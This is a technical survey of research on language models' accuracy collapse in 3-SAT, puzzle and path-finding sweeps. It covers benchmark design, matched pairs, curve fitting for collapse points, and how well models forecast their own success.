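In the simplest format, the model only judges whether a formula is satisfiable. This is not enough, because a model can be right about satisfiable formulas without being able to solve them. In results from Es-sebbani and colleagues, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model answered "satisfiable" to nearly everything. On one set of satisfiable formulas with 10 clauses, its verdict was always right, but its proposed assignment satisfied the formula in only 1.7% of cases. On unsatisfiable formulas with 10 clauses, its verdict was right 1.7% of the time.

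A better format has the model give a satisfying assignment or state that none exists, with a separate answer for giving up. Hazra and colleagues told models to output an empty list or dictionary if a formula had no solution. In one response they reproduce, the model wrote that solving the formula by hand was impractical and then output an empty dictionary. This would have counted as correct if the formula had been unsatisfiable.

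The checker should substitute the model's assignment into the formula and accept it if every clause holds. *BeyondBench* also accepts any valid solution. *NOLLI* admits only puzzles with a unique solution and checks for an exact match. That works for Sudoku but would distort a random 3-SAT sweep by excluding most satisfiable formulas and keeping the most constrained ones. If the model answers "unsatisfiable", there is no assignment to check, so the checker has to compare the answer with a solver's result.

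A sweep should count unfinished answers separately from wrong ones, because a model that fails by running out of tokens might have succeeded with a larger limit. *BeyondBench* reserves 15% of each model's token limit for wordy reasoning and shrinks any problem that would not fit in the remaining 85%.

### Three studies of 3-SAT

Studies of language models on 3-SAT seem to disagree about whether the threshold matters. Hazra and colleagues drew about 5,000 formulas with at most 10 variables and densities from 1 to 11. In their main test, each clause described one person's likes and dislikes, and the model had to choose a menu that satisfied everyone or report that none existed. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 were highly accurate at low and high densities, but their accuracy fell to about 10% in the hard region. DeepSeek R1 was more accurate in the hard region than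 these models were in the easy ones.

An accuracy of 10% is very low for this task. A model that always reported "none" would have scored about 50%, because about half of the formulas at the threshold have no solution. The four models must have proposed menus that did not work.

In *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026) used much larger formulas, with 75 variables. They generated 320 formulas at each of five densities from 3.5 to 5.5 and scored the models' verdicts. Most models called most formulas satisfiable at every density, so their accuracy was close to 100% at 3.5 and close to zero from 5.0 up. GPT-5 was the only model whose share of "satisfiable" verdicts roughly followed the true share, but it fell later and more gradually than the true share did.

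Zhang and colleagues also concluded that the models do not show the easy-hard-easy pattern, but they relied on a weak measure. The prompt asked each model to report how many guesses it had made, and the reported counts did not peak near the threshold. A model cannot reliably count its guesses, and the researchers later excluded the counts because those counts did not match the solver's effort.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SATURN*, argue that the threshold is a poor guide to difficulty for language models, because it comes from the behaviour of solvers. They trained two small models on satisfiability problems and proposed a difficulty score:

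log₂(variables) + 2 log₂(clauses) − literals per clause + variables / literals per clause.

For 7 variables and 20 three-literal clauses, the score is 10.8, and doubling the clauses raises it to 12.8. Across ten difficulty levels and four models, a linear fit to this score explained, on average, 67% of the variation in success within three attempts. Liu and colleagues describe the score as an estimate of the size of the solution space, but the formula that gives the expected number of solutions did worst of the five they compared, at 29%. They did not test distance from the threshold, so their results cannot show that solution-space size predicts difficulty better than that distance does.

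Their accuracy figures are more informative than the score. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's results on formulas with seven variables. Each row covers 100 formulas, and the model answered each formula 12 times. The share of assignments that solve a formula is calculated from how the formulas were generated.

| Literals per clause | Clauses | Assignments that solve it | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
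|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | about 8% | 21.5% | 64.6% |
| 3 | 40 | about 2% | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| 4 | 20 | about 28% | 30.1% | 57.3% |
| 4 | 40 | about 8% | 3.8% | 9.2% |
| 6 | 40 | about 53% | 24.4% | 36.4% |

Among the formulas with 40 clauses, accuracy before training rose from 2.3% to 24.4% as the clauses grew from three literals to six. The six-literal formulas are twice as long as the three-literal ones, so length alone cannot explain the failures. The share of assignments that satisfy a formula cannot explain them alone either. It is about 8% both for formulas with 20 three-literal clauses and for those with 40 four-literal clauses, yet accuracy was 21.5% on the first group and 3.8% on the second.

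Hazra and colleagues also found that models other than R1 did better on formulas that a larger share of variable assignments satisfy. In random 3-SAT, the expected share is (7/8)ᵐ, which depends only on the number of clauses, m. Formulas with a larger share therefore tend to be shorter, so this finding does not distinguish between the two explanations.

### Do size, prompt or model explain the disagreement?

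Formula size probably explains much of the difference between Hazra's results and Zhang's. Zhang and colleagues also ran a size sweep, with 70 unsatisfiable formulas at each size and densities from 3.5 to 4.0. The share that models recognised as unsatisfiable dropped sharply from 25 variables on. Most models were already failing at 75 variables, so a density sweep at that size could hardly show a dip. This explanation is untested because the size sweep included no densities past the threshold, where the same models might recover on small formulas.

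The wording of the prompt is a less likely reason, because Hazra and colleagues also gave models the formulas as plain lists of clauses, and accuracy again fell around the threshold. The definition of a correct answer matters more. At a density of 3.5, a model could score nearly 100% in Zhang's density sweep by always answering "satisfiable", whereas in Hazra's main test it had to produce a menu that worked. Zhang also told models to output results "with no extra explanation", which may have kept models without hidden reasoning from working through the formula.

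The choice of model clearly affects accuracy, as R1's lead on the same formulas shows. However, R1 could use up to 32,000 tokens for reasoning, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet was limited to 8,192 for its whole output. Changing the model does not remove the effect of formula size. DeepSeek's reasoning model was also in Zhang's density sweep, where it was mediocre at detecting unsatisfiable formulas with 75 variables.

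*SATURN* differs from the other two studies mainly in its labels. Every formula has a solution, because the generator first picks an assignment and then adds only clauses that it satisfies. The recovery that Hazra and colleagues saw at high densities came from formulas without a solution, which *SATURN* lacks. Its three-literal formulas reach a density of 5.7, where accuracy was lowest.

So the three studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. They do not show that formulas are hardest for models at the threshold, because Hazra's dip could still come partly from guessing. A direct test would give one model the same prompt at 10, 25 and 75 variables, over the full range of densities, with equal numbers of satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas at each density.

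### Matched pairs

A model can use superficial clues, such as the number of clauses, even when a test has equal numbers of satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas. Matched pairs, each with one satisfiable and one unsatisfiable formula that are almost identical, can help prevent this. *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision* (2018) describes a way to generate them. A program adds random clauses one at a time, and a solver checks the formula after each, until a clause makes it unsatisfiable. Negating one literal in that last clause gives the satisfiable partner.

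This always works. Suppose the last clause is "a or b or c". Since adding it removed every remaining solution, a, b and c were false in all of them. The clause "not-a or b or c" is therefore true in all of them, so the partner has every solution the formula had before the last step.

The program cannot choose the density with this method, because it stops as soon as no solutions remain. *Neural Approaches to SAT Solving* (2025) therefore uses such pairs alongside ordinary random 3-SAT formulas at a density of 4.26, about half of which are satisfiable. Zhang and colleagues instead started from unsatisfiable formulas at chosen densities and tried up to three small edits: negating a literal, replacing a variable, and deleting a clause. They stopped as soon as the formula became satisfiable.

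They then scored models with the Accurate Differentiation Rate (ADR), the share of pairs in which the model gets both verdicts right. Suppose a test set has 200 low-density formulas, 180 satisfiable and 20 unsatisfiable. A model that always answers "satisfiable" has an accuracy of 90%. If each of the 20 unsatisfiable formulas is paired with a satisfiable one, the model's accuracy on these 40 formulas is 50%, and its ADR is zero because it gets one verdict wrong in every pair.

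| Model's behaviour | Accuracy on the 200 formulas | Accuracy on pairs | ADR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "satisfiable" | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Right on 90% of satisfiable and 60% of unsatisfiable formulas | 87% | 75% | 50% to 60% |

The model in the bottom row is by far the best of the three, but on the unbalanced set it scores lower than the one that always answers "satisfiable". Its ADR is a range because the two success rates do not determine how often it gets both problems in a pair right. That share is at most 60%, and it could be as low as 50% if the model's failures, on 10% of one kind and 40% of the other, never occur in the same pair.

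Random guessing would give an expected ADR of 25%. On 3-SAT pairs, GPT-5's ADR fell from 79% at 25 variables to 35% at 50, which is not far above chance, and only about a fifth of its runs at 50 variables finished in time. Most models without extended reasoning scored below 20% at 25 or more variables, which is worse than chance. A tendency to give both members of a pair the same verdict would explain these low scores.

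In the satisfiable formula of a pair built by the 2018 method, each of the three variables in the last clause has the same value in every solution, whereas a typical low-density formula leaves most variables much freer. Results on pairs at a density of 3 may therefore generalize poorly to ordinary formulas at that density, so a study should test both.

### An example design

Suppose that in a pilot, a reasoning model appears to solve nearly all 30-variable formulas at a density of 3 and about half at 4.6. The main sweep then uses 30-variable formulas at eight densities, spaced more closely where accuracy is expected to fall. The accuracies in the table are invented, and the standard errors are for one answer per formula.

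| Density | Clauses | Matched pairs | Formulas in pairs | Assumed accuracy | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 90 | 200 | 400 | 98% | 0.7 |
| 3.4 | 102 | 200 | 400 | 97% | 0.9 |
| 3.8 | 114 | 200 | 400 | 90% | 1.5 |
| 4.2 | 126 | 100 | 200 | 70% | 3.2 |
| 4.6 | 138 | 100 | 200 | 50% | 3.5 |
| 5.0 | 150 | 100 | 200 | 55% | 3.5 |
| 5.6 | 168 | 100 | 200 | 70% | 3.2 |
| 6.4 | 192 | 100 | 200 | 80% | 2.8 |

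Each density also gets 100 ordinary random formulas, with the mix of satisfiable and unsatisfiable ones left to chance, bringing the total to 3,000. The model answers each formula five times so that the study can measure disagreement between answers. This gives 15,000 answers. If ρ is 0.5, the five answers reduce the standard error at density 4.6 from 3.5 to 2.7 points. Treating the 1,000 answers there as independent would give 1.6 points, which is too low.

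To build the pairs at low densities, the program draws formulas until it finds an unsatisfiable one, then looks for a single literal whose negation makes it satisfiable. At high densities it has to start from satisfiable formulas, because most unsatisfiable ones are several changes away from having a solution. At a density of 6.4, the expected number of solutions per formula is 2³⁰ × (7/8)¹⁹², or about 0.008, so fewer than 1 in 100 formulas is satisfiable, and the program must draw more than 12,000 to find 100. Checking that many takes little time, since a standard solver processed *SATURN*'s 1,000 test formulas, which are smaller, in 0.14 seconds.

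The model is prompted to give an assignment or answer "unsatisfiable" or "gave up". The prompt and token limit are the same at every level. The record for each formula includes the solver's number of guesses, the model's verdict, whether its assignment works, whether it finished and how many tokens it used. The solver's number of guesses is used to check that these formulas get harder and then easier, which is not guaranteed for matched pairs or formulas this small.

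The last part of the design is a short size sweep, which keeps the density at 4.2 and uses 100 pairs at each of 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 variables. The main sweep already includes the 30-variable level, so this adds 1,000 formulas and 5,000 answers. The 40-variable formulas have 168 clauses, as many as the 30-variable formulas at a density of 5.6, but they are close to the threshold, while those 30-variable formulas are well past it. If the solver confirms that the 40-variable formulas are harder, a confidence signal that follows hardness should show more uncertainty on them, and one that follows length should show about the same uncertainty on both sets.

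## Locating the accuracy collapse and checking that it is real

A sweep over difficulty levels gives one accuracy per level, and a plot of these accuracies often shows a sudden drop. A token limit, unsolvable puzzles, or a difficulty scale on which each level takes twice as many steps as the one before can all produce such a drop. Before testing whether confidence signals give advance warning, researchers have to rule out these causes, then estimate the level at which accuracy collapses and how uncertain that estimate is.

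### The Apple puzzle study

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple used three puzzles besides the Tower of Hanoi. In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers stand in a row with one gap between the colours. The two colours must swap places by sliding into the gap or jumping over one checker of the other colour, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is also present. In Blocks World, the model must rearrange stacks of blocks into a given order.

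The team tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and compared DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with V3, the ordinary model it was built from. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini, but only for accuracy. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per answer. The team analysed 25 answers for each puzzle at each size. A simulator played out each answer move by move, and a single illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

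On the smallest puzzles, the models without reasoning did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero, so reasoning only delayed the collapse. The size at which accuracy collapsed depended on the model and even more on the puzzle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly every five-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11, making its first illegal move as early as move 4.

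Reasoning length grew with puzzle size, then shrank near the collapse. This reversal was strongest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude. It happened at about the same puzzle size as the collapse, so it is not clear that it would come early enough to serve as a warning.

On easy Tower of Hanoi puzzles, Claude often found a correct solution early in its reasoning and then went on to try wrong ones. On medium puzzles, it tried wrong solutions first and found the correct one late. With eight or more disks, hardly any of the solutions it tried were correct.

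In a further test, the prompt for the Tower of Hanoi included pseudocode for the standard recursive solution, which fixes every move. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same number of disks, so the models seem to struggle with carrying out a long procedure rather than with finding one. Shojaee and colleagues report the same result for Checker Jumping, but this is weaker evidence because the pseudocode there is a general search that tries moves and backs out of dead ends. A model that follows it still has to find the solution.

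### Objections to the set-up

Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, argue that the models reached their token limit. They estimate that each Tower of Hanoi move takes about 8 tokens, so the 8,191 moves needed for thirteen disks would take about 65,500 tokens, which is more than the limit. They credit Lawsen, an earlier critic, with a similar point.

The arithmetic is right, but accuracy collapsed at seven to nine disks. Listing the 255 moves for eight disks takes about 2,000 tokens, or 3% of the limit. The first wrong move in these answers typically came around move 40 or 50, long before the end of the list. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed all towers with more than 12 disks. Even 12 may be too many, because the prompt required models to write out the complete list of moves for every candidate solution in their reasoning. At 12 disks,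 one list in the reasoning and another in the answer take about 65,500 tokens. The results for eight to ten disks don't have this problem.

Some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, because six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three people. Failures on those puzzles were not model errors, and the revised study keeps only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. This removes some of the zeros at the hard end, but accuracy had mostly collapsed by three pairs, where a solution exists. The number of pairs is still not the only thing that changes as the puzzles get harder, since the boat holds two people for up to three pairs and three people for four or five pairs.

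Khan and colleagues' main objection is that the models had to type out moves instead of writing a short program. They gave River Crossing to o4-mini, another OpenAI reasoning model, without tools. It failed on every non-trivial version, and in some cases it confidently declared a solvable puzzle "logically impossible". With Python, both o4-mini and the non-reasoning GPT-4o solved the versions with two to five pairs. On a version with 20 pairs and a boat that holds four, GPT-4o ran a faulty plan and did not notice the fault. o4-mini's first plan was also faulty, but it caught the fault by simulating the plan and found another that worked.

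These were individual conversations, so they don't provide success rates, but they agree with the near-perfect results that Koplow and colleagues got on logic circuits when models could run code. Because models can succeed with tools, the collapse is a limit on carrying out long procedures in text. That limit still affects users whose models have no tools or don't use them.

Random sampling might also have caused the errors. A model normally picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so a long answer has many chances to go wrong. Shojaee and colleagues reran R1 without this randomness, and it failed at eight disks. With sampling, it solved 18.2% of attempts at eight disks and failed from nine. So sampling did not cause the collapse and may have delayed it slightly. But the result without sampling is little more than a single wrong answer, because there is only one eight-disk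 puzzle and without randomness a model gives more or less the same answer to it every time.

The 18.2% figure also cannot come from exactly 25 answers. The count may differ because the team discarded answers that did not follow the requested format. Refitting such a curve requires the actual number of answers at each level.

### Small errors add up

The simplest rival explanation is that longer answers have more chances to go wrong, which would be true even if the set-up had no flaws. Suppose each move is right with probability p, regardless of the tower's size and the earlier moves. Then all m moves in an answer are right with probability pᵐ, as with the clauses of a long formula.

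| Disks | Moves | Solved if p = 0.99 | Solved if p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 94% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

With p = 0.99, accuracy falls from 73% at five disks to almost zero at ten, even though the model's reliability per move stays the same. The drop looks abrupt because the axis counts disks, and the number of moves roughly doubles with each added disk. Khan and colleagues make this argument with p = 0.9999, which gives 44% accuracy at 13 disks. They fairly criticize the Apple study for not comparing its curves with such a baseline.

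The comparison is possible because the baseline has a fixed steepness. With a constant error rate, accuracy falls from 90% to 10% as the number of moves grows about 22-fold, or by four and a half disks, whatever the value of p. A more reliable model's curve is further to the right but no steeper.

Claude's accuracy fell faster than that, from nearly 100% at five disks to nearly zero at eight. Suppose it got all 25 answers right at five disks and all 25 wrong at eight, which is roughly what the study reports. Because 25 answers is a small sample, its true accuracy at five disks could be as low as 86%. That would mean 99.5% accuracy per move, which predicts 29% accuracy at eight disks. The chance of 25 failures in a row would then be about 1 in 5,000. The value of p in Khan's example fits even worse, because it predicts 97% accuracy at eight disks.

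The accuracy curve gets flatter if a model uses a sound method in some attempts and a shaky one in others. If half the attempts are flawless and the other half have p = 0.98, the model solves 77% at five disks and still 50% at eight, because the flawless half never fails. A single error rate that gives 77% at five disks gives 11% at eight. So a fall steeper than the baseline means that accuracy per move got worse, either because the tower was bigger or because the answer was longer.

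The position of the first wrong move helps to tell these apart. Shojaee and colleagues found first errors around move 40 or 50 with eight disks, around move 100 with ten, and sometimes before move 50 with twelve. If accuracy per move depended only on how much the model had already written, first errors would come at about the same move in every large tower. Length alone therefore doesn't explain the pattern, which is too irregular to suggest anything else with confidence. An average first error at move 50 would mean an accuracy per move of p = 0.98, and at that accuracy a model would solve only 53% of five-disk towers. Claude solved nearly all of them, so its moves in the larger towers were less reliable.

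One error can also lead to others, as when a model misplaces a disk and then plans from the wrong position. This doesn't affect the argument here, because a single wrong move fails the whole answer, and the first wrong move can't be the result of an earlier one. It would matter if the scoring gave partial credit.

### Replotting against the number of steps

The same check works for any sweep with a known number of steps, using a plot of the natural logarithm of accuracy against the number of steps. With a constant error rate, the points lie on a straight line that starts at zero and has a slope of ln p, where p is the accuracy per step. If the points bend below that line, accuracy per step is falling as the number of steps grows. If they level off, accuracy per step differs between attempts or between problems.

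If a model can guess the right answer with probability g, the plot should correct for guessing by showing the logarithm of (accuracy − g) / (1 − g).

If a simulator has logged every move, a more direct test is to compare the share of correct moves among the first 31 for towers of five, six, seven and eight disks. These moves come at the same points in each answer, so any difference between towers must come from the puzzle. The test needs only the existing answers.

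Step counts are not comparable across puzzles, however. The reasoning models in the Apple study solved more than half of the Tower of Hanoi puzzles that need around 100 moves. Solving 50% of puzzles that need 127 moves implies an accuracy of 99.5% per move. If a model solves 5% of River Crossing puzzles that need 11 moves, its accuracy is only 76% per move. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models saw few larger River Crossing puzzles in training. Their data can't test this explanation, but they do show that the collapse point on one puzzle is of very little use for predicting the collapse point on another, even when both are measured in steps.

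### Finding paths in shuffled lists

In *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for a collapse in a task whose solutions do not grow exponentially. The prompt lists the links of a network in shuffled order, such as "5 leads to 3" and "3 leads to 6", and the model has to give a path from one node to another. The control parameter is the lookahead, the number of steps one has to search outwards from the start before only one first move can still lead to the goal. The lookahead ranged from 2 to 800, the start had 2, 4, 8 or 16 branches, and there were ten networks for each combination.

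On an older benchmark of the same kind, R1 scored 96% and o3-mini 99%, but that benchmark's hard problems have an average lookahead below 2, so they barely enter the range of the new test. In the new test, every model's accuracy dropped to zero. GPT-4o and V3 dropped first, followed by the reasoning models at lookaheads of around 100 to 200, or sooner with more branches. The full o3 model, which the team could afford to run only at lookaheads of 300 and 512, scored 10% with two branches and 0% otherwise. With ten networks per point, 10% is one correct answer, so the exact position of each drop is quite uncertain.

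R1 and o3-mini rarely reached their length limits. Their responses got shorter as the lookahead grew, much as in the Apple study. On hard networks, the models often wrongly concluded that no path existed, which may explain some of the shortening, since "no path" is a much shorter answer than a path with hundreds of nodes.

The most useful part of the study is a control with simple chains, in which every node leads to exactly one other, so there are no alternative paths to search. Models did much better on these but still failed on long ones. When Rameshkumar and colleagues listed the links in the right order, all models were nearly perfect. The answers were just as long, so neither their length nor a fixed rate of slips in writing them can explain the failures. Ordering the links removes the need to find the next one in a shuffled list.

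That list gets longer as the chain does, so each step becomes harder. Accuracy per step can therefore fall with size without any threshold in the model. R1's written reasoning fits this account. In 15 of 20 cases where it wrongly reported no path, it had overlooked a link that it needed and had already mentioned, and its later steps were consistent with the mistake.

The team also rewrote the networks as rules in English ("everyone that is inesam is imuack") and asked only for the next step of a proof. Accuracy collapsed much earlier, at lookaheads of about 16 to 32. Because the answer is a single step, errors cannot build up within it, though they can still build up in the reasoning before it.

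Accuracy levelled off at about 50% when there were two possible next steps and about 25% when there were four, because the models were guessing. GPT-4o appeared to do best on this test, but it wrote fewer than ten tokens per answer on average and was probably guessing more often than the others. If collapse were defined as zero accuracy, GPT-4o would seem never to have collapsed.

### Newer models on the same puzzles

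The eight-disk threshold and the lookaheads above come from models of early 2025. In April 2026, Utsho and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, along with the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on three of the four Apple puzzles. They report results by level instead of by number of disks or pairs, so their thresholds can't be compared directly with the earlier ones.

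River Crossing shows the clearest progress. GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro stayed reliable throughout, while the other four models often failed from level 2 on. In Checker Jumping, several models failed at level 2 and nearly all had failed by levels 5 and 6, though GPT-5 Pro stayed accurate longest. On the Tower of Hanoi, all six models solved levels 1 and 2, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved level 4. GPT-5 Pro, the strongest model overall, failed it. A model's rank on one puzzle therefore doesn't reliably predict where it will collapse on another.

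None of these thresholds describes the models of late 2026. The failures of Opus 4.8 and Sol 5.6 on deep logic circuits suggest that collapses have moved to harder problems rather than disappeared. A study of confidence signals therefore has to measure the collapse point on the same model, with the same prompt and in the same weeks as the signal, instead of taking it from a paper.

The April study's thresholds are hard to use for two reasons. First, it counts an answer as a "collapse" only if it is incomplete or unreadable, and counts a readable wrong answer as a "fail". A model's accuracy can therefore drop from perfect to zero without any collapse in this sense. Second, the study defines its levels partly by what models can do, describing level 5 as beyond the capacity of typical reasoning models. With levels spaced this way, a steep drop between two of them is weak evidence of how abruptly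 the model fails.

### Fitting the collapse point

Utsho and colleagues put the threshold where measured accuracy falls most steeply, but measurements can show a steepest drop even when true accuracy declines evenly. Suppose accuracy falls by exactly 10 points per level and a study has 25 problems at each level. When accuracy is near 50%, the measured difference between neighbouring levels has a standard error of 14 points, so which drop looks steepest is a matter of chance. Utsho and colleagues give no uncertainty for their thresholds and suggest segmented regression, which fits straight lines with a break between them, as a next step.

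A common alternative is the logistic curve:

accuracy = floor + (top − floor) / (1 + e^((x − c)/w)).

Here x is the difficulty level, "top" is the accuracy on easy problems, and "floor" is zero or the guessing rate. The curve is halfway between the two at x = c, so c is the collapse point. The width w is small for an abrupt drop and large for a gradual one. Accuracy falls from 90% to 10% of the distance between floor and top over about 4.4w levels.

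The published data in *Logical Phase Transitions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) are good material for practice. (This is a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who tested models on 75-variable formulas.) The study tested 16 models on logic problems in which a statement could be true, false or uncertain, so random guessing would get about a third right. *Logical Phase Transitions* reports that accuracy stays stable and then collapses abruptly, like water freezing.

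Their difficulty score is the square root of a weighted sum of a problem's logical operators and reasoning steps. "And" and "or" count 1 each, "not" and the quantifiers ("all", "some") 2, conditionals 3, "either … or but not both" 3.5, and each reasoning step 2. A problem with two "and"s, one "not", one conditional and three reasoning steps has a sum of 2 + 2 + 3 + 6 = 13, so its score is 3.6.

The scale captures more than length, since accuracy still fell from 78% to 50% as the score rose among problems of similar length (about 14 to 18 premises). But the weights and the square root were partly chosen to make the score correlate with model accuracy. The resulting correlation is −0.40, only slightly stronger than the −0.37 for the number of reasoning steps alone.

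The square root matters for the shape of the curve. Suppose every unit of the original sum has the same small chance of going wrong, and a model that goes wrong guesses. Accuracy then falls smoothly from the start as the sum grows. Plotted against the square root of the sum, the same curve has a flat top, a steep middle and a flat end. Its equation is

accuracy = 1/3 + 2/3 × e^(−hx²),

where x is the score and h sets the error rate. A model with a constant error rate would thus appear to go through a transition.

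The table compares this curve with two of the models, using the nine difficulty bins of *Logical Phase Transitions* and approximating the bin number as proportional to the score. The value of h is 0.055 for the first model and 0.026 for the second.

| Bin | Qwen2.5-7B, measured | Constant error rate | Qwen3-14B, measured | Constant error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 96.4% | 100.0% | 98.3% |
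| 2 | 85.1% | 86.8% | 94.6% | 93.4% |
| 3 | 74.9% | 74.0% | 82.3% | 86.1% |
| 4 | 60.0% | 61.0% | 84.1% | 77.3% |
| 5 | 54.3% | 50.2% | 79.0% | 68.1% |
| 6 | 37.4% | 42.5% | 70.1% | 59.5% |
| 7 | 38.9% | 37.8% | 45.5% | 52.0% |
| 8 | 36.6% | 35.3% | 32.0% | 46.0% |
| 9 | 33.3% | 34.1% | 34.3% | 41.4% |

For Qwen2.5-7B, a curve with one free parameter comes within about 5 points of every accuracy measurement, so the measurements give no reason to believe there is a threshold. Accuracy also declines gradually for many of the other models. GPT-4.1 Mini, for example, falls from 95% to 44% without losing more than 13 points between neighbouring bins.

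Qwen3-14B fits the constant-error curve less well than Qwen2.5-7B does. Its accuracy is 7 to 11 points above the curve in bins 4 to 6 and 14 points below it in bin 8. If each bin held 100 problems, misses this large would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 times, while those for Qwen2.5-7B would be unremarkable. Some aspect of Qwen3-14B's reliability does get worse in the harder bins.

Qwen3-14B's accuracy drops more steeply than compounding errors would produce, but not in a clean break. A logistic curve with a top of 92%, a collapse point of 6.2 and a width of 0.75 has a root-mean-square error of 5 points. The constant-error curve, in which errors compound, is off by 8 points. The best-fitting break, with accuracy constant at 85% up to bin 6 and at 37% from bin 7 on, is off by about 9 points.

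This comparison is only a first look, since the logistic curve and the break each have three parameters and the constant-error curve has one. A proper comparison uses the number of right and wrong answers in each bin. We can compute how probable these counts are under each fitted curve and subtract a penalty for every parameter, as the Akaike information criterion does. Or we can leave out a level, fit the curves to the rest and check which best predicts the missing level. Both methods need several levels inside the drop. If accuracy is 95% at one level and 5% at the next, a steep logistic curve and a break fit equally well, and only testing levels in between can distinguish them.

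Resampling is an easy way to estimate the uncertainty of the collapse point, c. A program randomly draws problems with replacement from each difficulty level, taking as many as the level originally had. If the model answered each problem several times, the program keeps all the answers to a problem together. It then refits the curve and records c. After 1,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the recorded values gives a 95% confidence interval for c.

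For planning, the standard error of the collapse point is roughly the standard error of the accuracy near that point divided by the slope of the curve there. The slope of the logistic curve at its midpoint is (top − floor) / 4w, which is about 20 points per bin for Qwen3-14B. With 100 problems per bin, the accuracy has a standard error of 5 points, so the collapse point has a standard error of a quarter of a bin, and its 95% interval runs from about 5.7 to 6.7. With 25 problems per bin, the interval runs from about 5.2 to 7.2.

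Suppose a confidence signal for this model dropped at a difficulty of 5.5. With 100 problems per bin, the drop would be just outside the interval, so we could conclude that it came before the collapse, but with 25 we couldn't tell. A drop at bin 3 would certainly come before the collapse, but by then the model's accuracy had already fallen from 100% to 82%. A user tracking only accuracy would have noticed the problem, so the confidence signal would have to give a better warning than accuracy does.

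## Asking the model how confident it is

The simplest confidence signal is the model's own estimate of its chance of success. Anyone can ask for it, even with commercial models that hide their token probabilities and hidden states. As problems get harder, this estimate should fall at least as fast as accuracy, and to give advance warning it must start falling before accuracy does. In most tests so far, stated confidence falls on harder problems, but by less than accuracy.

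### Before, during and after an attempt

An estimate made before the attempt shows whether the model can judge a problem from its description. It takes very little compute, and a user can ask for it at difficulty levels the model has never tried. The main risk is that the model solves the problem first and then reports on its solution. *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk* (2026) uses a prompt that forbids working out even intermediate steps and limits the reply to 256 tokens. However, the prompt also includes the problem's difficulty score. In a sweep across difficulty levels, this would spoil the measurement, because the model could lower its estimate as the score rises. Even without a score, the problem description gives the number of disks or clauses, so a falling estimate may only reflect the rule that bigger problems are harder.

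Researchers can ask a model how confident it is during an attempt. If the model uses tools, they can ask after each tool call. If it reasons in text, they can interrupt the reasoning and make it give an answer and its confidence immediately. These estimates show whether the model's confidence drops when an attempt starts to go wrong.

After an attempt, the model can base its confidence on everything it wrote. It can report that confidence with its answer, or a fresh session can review the reasoning. Either method tests whether bad solutions get lower confidence. In a sweep across difficulty levels, it could also show confidence falling while the answers are still right, but every estimate requires a full attempt.

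### Forecasts on harder tasks

In terminal tasks, a model types commands to do jobs such as configuring a server or repairing code. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) asked three models to estimate their probability of success on each task from its description alone. The tasks came from two benchmarks, TBLite and the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1.

All three models were overconfident on both benchmarks. The strongest, GLM-5.2, succeeded in 72.8% of attempts on TBLite and 62.3% on Terminal-Bench. Its forecasts averaged about 86% and 77%, which were 13 and 15 points too high. The much smaller Qwen3.5-9B's success rate fell from 42.0% on TBLite to 21.6% on Terminal-Bench, while its average forecast fell from about 80% to 63%. The forecasts fell 80 to 90% as much as accuracy did, but they started far too high.

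These averages hide large errors on single tasks. On one task, GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none, but both had predicted an 88% chance of success.

Forecasts can be even further off when the model can't solve most of the problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle. The model gave a probability for each, then spent about three weeks trying to prove or disprove them. Khaitan and colleagues excluded 13, mostly because they were already solved or badly stated. The model settled 9 of the other 87 (10.3%), but its average forecast was 61.7%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time.

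The forecasts still carried some information. The model settled 6 of the 26 conjectures it rated at 70% or more, and only 3 of the other 61. The AUROC was 0.714, but with nine successes its standard error is about 0.10, so the true value could be close to chance. Five of the nine successes also came from two groups of linked problems, which further weakens the evidence.

The 51-point gap is partly due to how the model chose the problems. It kept only those it gave at least 50%, so its average forecast could not be lower than that. Selecting high estimates also picks out many that are too high by chance. The study therefore can't show whether the model would give a hopeless conjecture a forecast as low as 10%.

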